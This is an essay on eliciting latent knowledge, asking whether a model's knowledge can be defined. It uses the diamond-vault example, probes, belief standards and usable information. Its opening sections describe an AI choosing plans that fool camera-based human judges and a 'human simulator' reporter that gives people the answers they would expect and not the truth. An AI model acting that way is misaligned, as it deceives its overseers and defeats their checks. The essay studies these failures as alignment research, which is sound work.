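# Does "what a model knows" have a principled definition? Sceptical arguments and what they mean for eliciting latent knowledge

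## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and its undefined term

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world when people cannot check its answers. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Latent knowledge is whatever a trained model supposedly knows but does not show in its ordinary outputs. A model that predicts the weather, a market or a chemical reaction better than any person may well have learned facts that its users would like to know, but training it to predict does not train it to report them.

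Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a report of the same name for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They acknowledged that they had not defined "knows", but argued that research could go ahead anyway. If nobody can define the term, though, it is fair to ask whether ELK is a well-posed problem.

### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators (computer-controlled moving parts) that can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. People can watch the camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so they use an AI to operate them.

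This AI is built around a trained model called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video this second model would rate well.

The search selects action sequences by how the video looks. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. The judges would rate these futures as highly as ones in which the diamond stays put. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. Once the security system is capable enough, people would be adding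 sensors to guard against the system itself, and it may still find a plan that defeats every sensor.

Suppose a robber will put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond. Unless the forecast was luck, something in the predictor's computation has to reflect the screen, so it seems natural to say that the predictor knows about the tampering. Whether the diamond is in the room is also a plain fact, and if people could ask about it and get an honest answer, they could throw out bad plans without understanding how any of them worked.

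### Two reporters that fit the same data

The reporter is a component that learns to answer people's questions using the predictor's internal computation. In a neural network, this computation consists of intermediate numbers called activations. Each layer of units takes numbers from the layer before and passes new ones to the next. Any information the predictor has computed about the robber must be somewhere in these activations, but nobody has labelled it.

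A probe is about the simplest tool for reading activations. It is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a single fact from them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still describes ELK in the terms of 2021, cites work in which probes found directions in activation space (fixed weightings of the activations) that recover truth-related information without labels for the internal states. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks there is something to read, but it does not tell us how a given model stores a given belief. *Two Challenges for ELK* lists this as a separate difficulty, since a model's beliefs must somehow show up in its neural activity, but we do not know how the model encodes them.

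The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault so that people can follow everything that happens. They reward the reporter when it answers their questions correctly, and hope that it keeps answering correctly when the plans get too complicated for them to follow.

Christiano and colleagues show why this may fail by imagining a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark which variable depends on which, and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, works out probabilities for everything else, and reads off the rest of the video. In their example, people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one, with variables like "where the diamond is". Real networks are messier, but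 a predictor could work this way, so a training method that fails on such a predictor does not work in every case.

One of the two reporters, the direct translator, converts the values of the predictor's variables into values for the human's variables. If the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space, the direct translator can search those points for the diamond, set the human's variable for its location to "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", and answer from that value.

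The human simulator discards nearly all of this. It uses only the opening video, the actions and the predicted ending to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the video shows a diamond and nothing looks odd, it answers that the diamond is safe.

People are right about everything in the training data, so the truth always matches what a person would conclude. The honest reporter and the human simulator therefore give identical answers and get identical loss, the number that training reduces. More data of this kind won't separate them. Their answers differ only when a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people, which is when an honest answer would be useful. Systematic mistakes in people's labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the honest reporter.

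*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If an evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

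### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to find in that world, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder may then argue that this counterexample is incoherent or that training would not produce the bad reporter. If the counterexample survives, the strategy fails and the builder needs a new one.

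The breaker's story does not have to be likely, because the builder is trying to solve the worst-case problem, which is to find a training strategy that gets honest reports however the predictor works inside. The bar is this high for fear that methods that work on today's systems will fail soon after systems become more capable than their makers, with little warning and little time to invent new ones. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

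In one round, the builder suggests penalising complicated reporters, because a dictionary between two sets of variables should be simpler than a full model of how people reason. The breaker responds by making the predictor enormous. The dictionary can then grow with no obvious limit, while the human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model. The builder next tries to improve the labels by letting people replace their own model of the world with whichever one predicts best. The breaker replies that the best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". This is called an ontology mismatch, where the predictor describes the world with variables that do not line up with human concepts. When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

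The game is attractive because people can play it without first settling what the goal is. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that encourages newcomers to take part, recommends the game partly because a player only has to come up with one move and one counter-move, rather than make progress on ill-defined goals.

Deciding whether the breaker has won still depends on the undefined word "know". The breaker must show three things. First, the model must understand the question, and it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the terms. Second, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, which normally means that the question is about something concrete and the situation is a central example of its type. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a central example of undetectable robbery, but someone replacing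 the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. According to Christiano and colleagues, this is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

### Seven criteria in place of a definition

What would show that a model knows its answer is wrong? An appendix to the 2021 report has a list of features that, taken together, strongly suggest it. Let the bad answer be "the diamond is in the room" and the better one "it is not". In plain words, the criteria are these:

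1. The question is about something out in the world, and its meaning is clear both in this case and in the training examples.
2. The two answers are very different, so that the gap between them is large next to any uncertainty or any vagueness in the terms.
3. The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out the truth themselves and reward it for agreeing.
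5. The thing matters to the task for which people trained the model. Had the diamond been somewhere else, different outputs would have scored well.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with the thing, and this correlation is part of what causes the model's low loss.
7. On this particular input, the model does much better than it would in a world where the bad answer was true, and it does so because of that same feature.

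This requires much more than a correlation between some activation and the diamond. The sixth item excludes an activation that tracks the diamond but that the rest of the network ignores. The seventh requires that the network use the feature in the case at hand. If the robber's screen later rips, and the predictor forecasts both the rip and what the camera will show through it, the predictor could hardly have done so without some feature that tracks the screen. In a world with no screen, the same forecast would have been bad.

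Christiano and colleagues do not offer their criteria as necessary conditions for knowledge, and they do not know how to define or test for them in an arbitrary situation. They also imagine a case that meets every criterion although, intuitively, the model did not really know, which would show that the criteria are not sufficient either. If such a case turned up, builder and breaker would have to debate it. Christiano and colleagues expect no formal definition until someone solves the problem, and in the meantime "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They call this unsatisfying, but defend it on the grounds that every strategy so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

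Another gap concerns the direct translator, which relies on functions to turn the predictor's variables into human ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes in a footnote that it has no precise way to specify what these functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. It offers the intuition that the predictor's variables correspond to reality somehow, because the predictions are accurate, and that the human variables do too. A direct translator would go from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human variables. But "correspond to reality somehow" is about as unclear as "knows", so the intuition does not resolve the difficulty.

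In a small enough world, we can write the functions down. One of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only total counts over large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. Each object is a particular pattern of cells, so the translator looks for that pattern. A large neural network may not allow such a simple translation. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter that is allowed to be so complicated can easily produce the structure its examiners hope to find, even if the predictor lacks it.

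*ELK Thought Dump* notes that the framing of ELK depends on a word without a precise definition, and tries a definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. The two "would" conditions cause trouble. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and expects the last one to fall. If some outside force held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on one natural reading of "would" it never knew the domino would fall. The post therefore suggests replacing these two counterfactual conditions with conditional probabilities, which reduces them to a high correlation between the fact and the report. This fixes the domino case, but the definition still requires the predictor to believe the fact, and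 finding out what the predictor believes is the task that ELK sets.

### What a principled definition would have to do

A principled definition would determine what a model knows from facts about the model and its world, without case-by-case human judgement. To serve its purpose, it must meet four requirements.

A definition of what a model knows has to be determinate, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for a given model, input and question. The 2021 criteria are not determinate because they set no thresholds for phrases like "robustly correlated" and "significantly lower loss".

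The definition has to be independent of the observer. What the predictor knows about the diamond should not change when a cleverer or better-equipped team examines the predictor. Otherwise a report could count as honest for one audience and dishonest for another even though the predictor had not changed.

The definition has to apply to any network because the solution must work in the worst case. If a definition works only for predictors that reason with Bayes nets, the breaker can describe a predictor that reasons in some other way.

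Finally, the definition has to be right in clear cases, meaning cases in which every reasonable account of knowledge gives the same answer. This requirement rules out trivial definitions. For example, one could stipulate that a model knows exactly what its outputs show. That definition is determinate, independent of the observer, and applicable to anything with outputs. But it would imply that the predictor in the vault knows nothing about the screen in front of the lens, and so would exclude the latent knowledge we want to elicit.

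The most careful recent attempt shows how hard it is to meet all four at once. Friedl and colleagues complain that the field has lacked a formal framework that identifies what ELK research should aim at, and they supply one. They represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, $M^A$, which assigns probabilities to the values of variables. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if no other value is more probable on what the agent observes:

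$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \ge \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every value } \hat{y}.$$

Given $M^A$, this is determinate, and it is what one would want an honest weather forecaster to do. It assumes that the agent has a subjective model of the required form and that this model contains the same variables as the world people are asking about. The second assumption excludes ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and say that mismatch may make ELK hard even to define for advanced systems, since it is unclear what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. They also note that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and they use the word in its common-sense meaning.

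### The sceptical argument

So far this shows only that nobody has found a principled definition. A sceptic makes the stronger claim that there is none to find. Few writers have set out the whole case against ELK in this form, and what follows is a reconstruction from pieces that different people hold:

1. The goal of ELK is a reporter that says what the predictor knows.
2. Such a goal is well defined only if there is a fact about what the predictor knows, which the reporter's answers can match or fail to match.
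3. There is no such fact.
4. Therefore the goal of ELK is not well defined.

If the argument works, the worst-case problem is ill-posed because its conditions do not determine what would count as a solution. That would be worse for researchers than an impossibility theorem, which would at least establish what they cannot achieve.

The first premise closely follows the wording of Christiano and colleagues, who want a training strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows no matter how training shapes its internals. One can avoid this premise by choosing another goal, such as flagging outputs that a model produces for an unusual internal reason. Christiano and colleagues would probably dispute the second premise, since they think unambiguous failures give research enough to aim at even if there is no general fact about what a model knows. The third premise is the most important philosophically.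 A sceptic who asserts it can accept that the predictor's forecasts are accurate and that its activations carry information about the diamond, but denies that this amounts to a fact about what the predictor knows.

There are four main grounds for saying so. First, knowledge in a network may come in degrees, so that nothing marks the point at which partial sensitivity to the diamond becomes knowing where it is. Second, knowledge may be relative to the observer, because whether some activations contain a usable fact depends on who is reading them and with what resources. Third, too many interpretations may fit the same network, each mapping its internal states onto claims about the world, and nothing in the network would single out the correct one. Fourth, talk of knowledge may belong to the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent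 with beliefs and desires. In that case, "the predictor knows about the screen" usefully describes what the predictor does, but there is no further inner fact for a reporter to report.

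## The argument that knowledge comes in degrees

The vault predictor might have activations that vary with the diamond's position, but only slightly or only for some kinds of theft, or the rest of the network might hardly respond to them. So we can imagine a long series of predictors, from one that doesn't track the diamond at all to one that tracks it perfectly, with only a tiny change in weights between each and the next. It is hard to believe that any one of these changes gives a predictor knowledge of the diamond's position. A sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which of these predictors know where the diamond is, and so nothing definite for a reporter to report.

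The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, which most people do not take to show that there are no heaps. Whether the sceptic's version is more convincing depends on what "graded" means.

### Credence, vagueness and partial possession

A credence is a degree of confidence, usually written as a probability between 0 and 1. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the diamond being in the room, that is a definite fact about the predictor. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty already allows for credences, and a reporter could also state the 0.7.

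A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives the example of a man who is five foot eleven. In some conversations it is enough to say that he is or isn't tall, but a careful speaker gives his exact height instead. If "knows" were vague in only this way, researchers could stop arguing about the word and report the underlying quantity.

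In partial possession, a person or a model has some of the cluster of behaviour that normally comes with a belief but lacks the rest. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, ask whether a language model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. This problem is different from both low confidence and the vagueness of a word.

These three can vary independently. Someone who gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads definitely has a credence of 0.5, so they are not a borderline case. Someone can also assert something with total confidence and then act as if it were false.

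Philosophers mostly discuss partial possession as a matter of belief, but it also applies to knowledge if knowing something requires believing it. Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and four of them include belief. One of these could remove the grey area by requiring the model to believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. But a model that missed one remote consequence would then not know the fact, so hardly any model would know anything. A more forgiving definition requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right, but "probably" and "relevant" are both matters of degree.

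### Believing something only in part

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) develops a theory of belief centred on the idea that a person can partly have a belief. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. Each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to look there when they want a beer, to be surprised if the fridge is empty, and to infer that there is beer in the house. On this theory, to believe something is just to match its stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

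Some failures to match do not count against having a belief. For example, a man who doesn't want to share his beer may deny having any while still believing it is there. When enough failures do count, the person is in what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between state, where it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it.

One of his cases is Ben, a driver who reads an email saying that his usual bridge will be closed for a month. Ben realises at once that he will need another route, but he still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He forgets to leave extra time, and it does not occur to him that the new route passes the dry cleaners.

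Ben would tell anyone who asked, with complete confidence, that the bridge is closed, so it would be a mistake to average his tendencies into a credence of about 0.6. A person with that credence would hedge when asked, and might check the traffic news. Schwitzgebel makes this point about similar cases, and also denies that the difficulty comes from our ignorance. On his view, we could know everything about how Ben tends to act and feel and still have no yes-or-no answer about whether he believes the bridge is closed, because there is no further fact to find.

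A model could be in Ben's position. Suppose a delivery company's planning model has the same email in its input. It always answers that the bridge is closed when asked whether it is open, but when asked to plan tomorrow's deliveries, it routes the vans across the bridge. Someone who only wants an answer about the bridge can say that the model knows it is closed, but someone who has to rely on the schedule should not say so.

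In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel says that to have a belief-like state, a text-only model would need to consistently state the fact when asked, mention it when relevant, rarely deny it, draw the obvious inferences from it, and stay stable unless new evidence came in. He calls this state "belief*" because he thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience, and that a system without it could at best be an in-between believer. The delivery model meets the condition about direct questions but fails the one about inferences. A real model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did something comparable when Schwitzgebel asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended the same reply with cobalt.

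If Schwitzgebel is right, belief has no principled definition. Which respects and degrees of match count as appropriate varies with context, and he leaves this to the judgement of the person ascribing the belief, which a principled definition was supposed to do without. But his theory supports the sceptic less than it may seem to, because he thinks that only the best short description of the believer's mental state changes with context, not the state itself. The delivery model has a definite profile of answers and plans, which anyone can investigate. In the in-between cases, no fact settles whether this profile counts as knowing.

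Not everyone accepts the theory. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief is whatever governs our thoughtful responses. On their view, Ben believes the bridge is closed, but his habits have not yet changed. Darrell Rowbottom would say that Ben shifts between two beliefs. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) uses the term "deep accounts" for theories on which a belief is something inside the believer that causes the pattern of behaviour, rather than the pattern itself. On a deep account, Ben may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it.

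The deep view suits ELK rather well, since a reporter is meant to read what is inside the predictor whether or not it shows in behaviour. Perhaps the delivery model has stored the closure too, and the planning part of its computation does not retrieve it. But a deep account has to specify which internal states count as stored beliefs, and that is again a matter of degree.

### Four standards for a belief inside a network

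*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting an internal representation in a large language model (LLM) as belief-like. A candidate representation consists of a pattern of activations and a way of decoding it, such as a probe.

Accuracy means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The degree of accuracy is the share of right answers or, for probabilities, a score that rewards confidence in truths and penalises confidence in falsehoods. The test questions need settled answers, which is a weakness because on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online.

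Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, a rephrased sentence should get the same verdict as the original, and the decoding should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Since people are not perfectly coherent either, Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, and one can measure how far a set of credences departs from the laws of probability.

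Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. At one extreme, a single direction in activation space marks truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction does so consistently even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between.

Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test for use by editing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If they push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use. The evidence is stronger the more systematically such edits worsen the model's performance.

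Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a representation does on these four standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They do not say how much extra accuracy would make up for a lack of use. This matters because, in practice, representations do better on some standards than on others. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply the standards to real models and find strong accuracy in the large ones and reliable use, but only moderate coherence. They find uniformity when they train the probes on diverse data. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) extends the standards to emotion-like states in models. It finds the best support for use and partial support for coherence, while uniformity is not yet established and accuracy has no direct counterpart.

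Here is an invented example of the trouble this can cause. Researchers find two representations in the vault's predictor, A and B, and each decodes into an answer about whether the diamond is in the vault. They score both from 0 to 1 on the four standards:

| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Representation B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

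Now the search procedure proposes a plan in which a robber puts a screen in front of the camera. A decodes to "the diamond is in the vault" and B decodes to "the diamond is gone". Which one is the model's belief?

A is ahead on three standards and B is far ahead on one. To get a single winner, the researchers need weights. Let $w$ be the weight on use, and let the other three standards share the remainder equally. The total scores are then

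$$S_A = 0.9(1-w) + 0.3w, \qquad S_B = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

With equal weights on all four standards, $w$ is 0.25, and A wins by 0.75 to 0.675. If use gets half the weight, B wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The ranking reverses at $w = 1/3$. More data about the network would not settle which one wins, because the researchers already agree on all eight scores. The scores themselves also depend on a choice, since somebody had to decide that 0.9 for coherence is as good as 0.9 for use.

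### From graded to undefined

The claim that knowledge comes in degrees does not by itself imply that there is no fact about knowledge. Temperature also comes in degrees, and the water in a kettle has a definite temperature even though no sharp line separates cold water from hot. If the predictors in the row at the start of the argument differed only in how strongly they tracked the diamond, a definition could assign each of them a degree of knowledge without saying where knowing begins.

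A and B are hard to rank because there is no agreed way to combine the four standards. Physical fitness raises the same problem. A marathon runner and a weightlifter may each be fitter than the other in some respect, and which of them is fitter overall depends on what the fitness is for. Still, both are fitter than someone who cannot climb the stairs. Similarly, a representation that is ahead of another on all four standards ranks higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses.

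Some philosophers accept that belief can vary by degree along several dimensions. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) recommends describing belief-like states in LLMs this way, using dimensions such as how well the states respond to evidence and how freely they combine in inference. It draws on Andy Egan's suggestion that certain delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. For example, a patient may insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet never work out what this would imply about the rest of the world. Such a description can be exact without reducing to "believes" or "does not believe".

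A reporter, however, has to answer the question about the diamond and cannot give a profile instead. This makes the missing weights less of a problem, because they matter only where the candidates disagree. If A and B both decode to "the diamond is gone", the reporter can say so without anyone deciding which of them is the real belief.

Where they disagree, ELK gives a reason to put a lot of weight on use. A might represent what a person watching the video would conclude. Like the human simulator, it would be right wherever people can check the answers, so it would score well on accuracy. It could also be coherent and uniform. But what the person would conclude doesn't affect what the camera will show, so a model that predicts videos would gain little from using it. The 2021 criteria also support giving weight to use, since they require a feature that helps cause the model's low loss.

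This favours B, and any weight on use above a third is enough to choose it. But the threshold would be different for another pair of representations. Use also cannot take all the weight, because the network might rely heavily on a representation so incoherent that it decodes to both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" on the same input, and it would be odd to call that a belief about the diamond. So the purpose of ELK narrows the range of reasonable weights but does not determine them exactly.

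### Whether capability shrinks the grey area

Discussing the 2021 report, Christiano said that talking about what models "really know" gets more complicated as they get dumber. He thought the subject was extremely subtle for any model, but he expected smarter models to definitely know many more things, which makes it easier to notice when a method has definitely failed. This is one reason to build counterexamples around very capable predictors.

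There is now some evidence that he was right. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, ratings in words, decisions and bets. To test whether a single hidden number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16, they inferred the number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

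This works well for highly capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also tried *two* hidden numbers per case and found no detectable improvement, which is what we would expect if the several scales of belief reduced to one.

Partial possession appears in their data as sensitivity to wording. Suppose a doctor should order a test whenever the chance of disease is above one third. One can give a model this threshold directly, tell it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at two to one. These are the same decision for anyone who maximises expected value, but weaker models often need more confidence to act when the decision is framed as a bet. The effect largely disappears in the strongest models.

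These are one-off decisions about a yes-or-no matter, though, and every prompt raises the matter explicitly. The delivery model failed to use a fact when nobody mentioned it, and a model could do very well on all 16 prompts and still fail in that way. The inferred belief can also depend on the run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before answering, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. What the model believes overall may therefore be less definite than what it believes on a given occasion. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another scale by separating how strongly a model holds a belief from how stable that belief is within its wider system of beliefs.

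Schwitzgebel's blog post *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015) suggests a reason why capability would help, although the post is about people. There is nothing wrong with being outgoing on some days and shy on others, but something has gone wrong with a person who treats the Earth as the third planet on some days and the fourth on others. He tentatively suggests that beliefs are useful because they track the world and guide action accordingly, which a badly splintered belief cannot do. If so, training that rewards success should tend to remove splintering wherever it hurts performance.

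In the vault, the predictor may do well in training without connecting what it has computed about the diamond to anything it could say, because it is rewarded only for forecasting videos and never for answering questions. A more capable predictor will also take on harder problems, and it may only partly master them, just as a weaker model partly masters the periodic table. Clear cases of knowledge can therefore become more numerous without eliminating the borderline ones.

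A trend among real models also doesn't restrict the worst-case problem, where the breaker may describe any predictor, including a highly capable one that stores the diamond's position twice in forms that sometimes disagree. But this predictor would be a poor choice for the breaker, who has to show that the model definitely knows its answer is wrong. That becomes harder to show the more the two stored positions disagree.

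## The argument that knowledge depends on who is reading the network

An encrypted page contains the whole message, but only someone who can break the code can read it. The vault predictor's activations could be similar. One team of researchers might extract the diamond's position from them while another team, with cruder tools, finds nothing. A sceptic concludes that the predictor knows where the diamond is relative to the first team but not relative to the second, and that there is no further fact about what it knows. This argument doesn't depend on vagueness, since each team may get a definite result.

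### Information a reader can use

Claude Shannon's information theory seems to offer a measure that leaves readers out. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and let $X$ be the predictor's activations. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the activations. It is 1 bit if "in" and "out" are equally likely. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the difference is the mutual information:

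$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

The formula for mutual information doesn't mention a reader, but it implicitly assumes one with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader with limited computing power may be unable to learn the plans from them.

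Their alternative starts from a class $\mathcal V$ of readers. A reader is a function that takes the activations, or nothing at all, and gives a probability for each possible value of $Y$. Its log loss on a case is minus the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the true value, so certainty in the truth costs nothing and a 50% guess costs 1 bit. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that readers in the class can reach or approach when they see the activations, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest when they see nothing. Usable information measures how far seeing the activations brings this loss down:

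$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\rightarrow Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

This measure equals the mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, but it can be much lower for a smaller class. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", which fits the sceptic's claim that what a network knows depends on who is reading it.

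Processing data can also increase usable information, whereas it can never increase mutual information, a result called the data processing inequality. For example, decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader who cannot break codes, so the usable information for that reader rises. This fits neural networks fairly well. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add Shannon information about the world, but it can make the information already there much easier to read.

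### A fact stored in two bits

Suppose the predictor has two independent activations, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The diamond is in the vault exactly when the two differ, that is, when their exclusive-or is 1.

| A | B | Is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

The answer is yes in half the rows, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The two bits together determine $Y$, so $H(Y\mid X)$ is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, although either bit alone gives no information about $Y$.

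A linear reader computes a score $z=w_1A+w_2B+c$ and turns it into a probability of "yes", which is 50% when $z$ is 0 and grows with $z$. Its scores in the two "yes" rows add up to $w_1+w_2+2c$, and so do its scores in the two "no" rows. So whatever its weights, its average score is the same whether the diamond is there or gone. Because log loss rises more for a confident mistake than it falls for an equally confident correct answer, a linear reader does best by answering 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Its usable information is therefore $1-1=0$ bits.

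A two-layer reader can first compute $h_1=\max(0,A+B)$ and $h_2=\max(0,A+B-1)$, and then $h_1-2h_2$, which is 1 in the "yes" rows and 0 in the "no" rows. The reader can turn that value into probabilities arbitrarily close to certainty, so the loss approaches 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

The predictor is the same in both calculations. If a later layer of the predictor itself computed $h_1-2h_2$, a linear reader attached to that layer would also recover the whole bit.

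The same can be true of real representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a fact in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of total information about that fact but little usable information.

### Weak probes, strong probes and control tasks

A weak probe may therefore miss information that is in the network, as the linear reader does, while a strong probe may compute the answer itself, in which case its success is evidence about the probe rather than the network.

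Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure the second problem. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They also created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

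| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three perform almost identically on the real task, but the big probe can learn nonsense almost as well as grammar. The choice of measure also affects which layer of ELMo seems to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the individual word. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as others had done.

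Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind this worry. They argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding the answer. A probe's loss can fall below the true remaining uncertainty about the answer only by luck in a finite sample, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also objected to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

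They state openly that their position implies a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about BERT, the language model they studied. Two different sentences practically never get identical representations from BERT, so an ideal reader could always recover the sentence from its representation. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

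The same reasoning applies to the vault. The predictor's activations can't contain more Shannon information about the diamond than its inputs do, and an untrained network with random weights may preserve all of it. A hard disk storing the opening video and the action sequence would preserve it too. If knowing were just having mutual information, the disk would know about the robber's screen as well as the predictor does, even though an ideal reader would have to supply all the physics and reasoning needed to infer the screen from the disk's contents. Mutual information may be independent of the observer, but as a definition of knowledge it is wrong in clear cases like this one.

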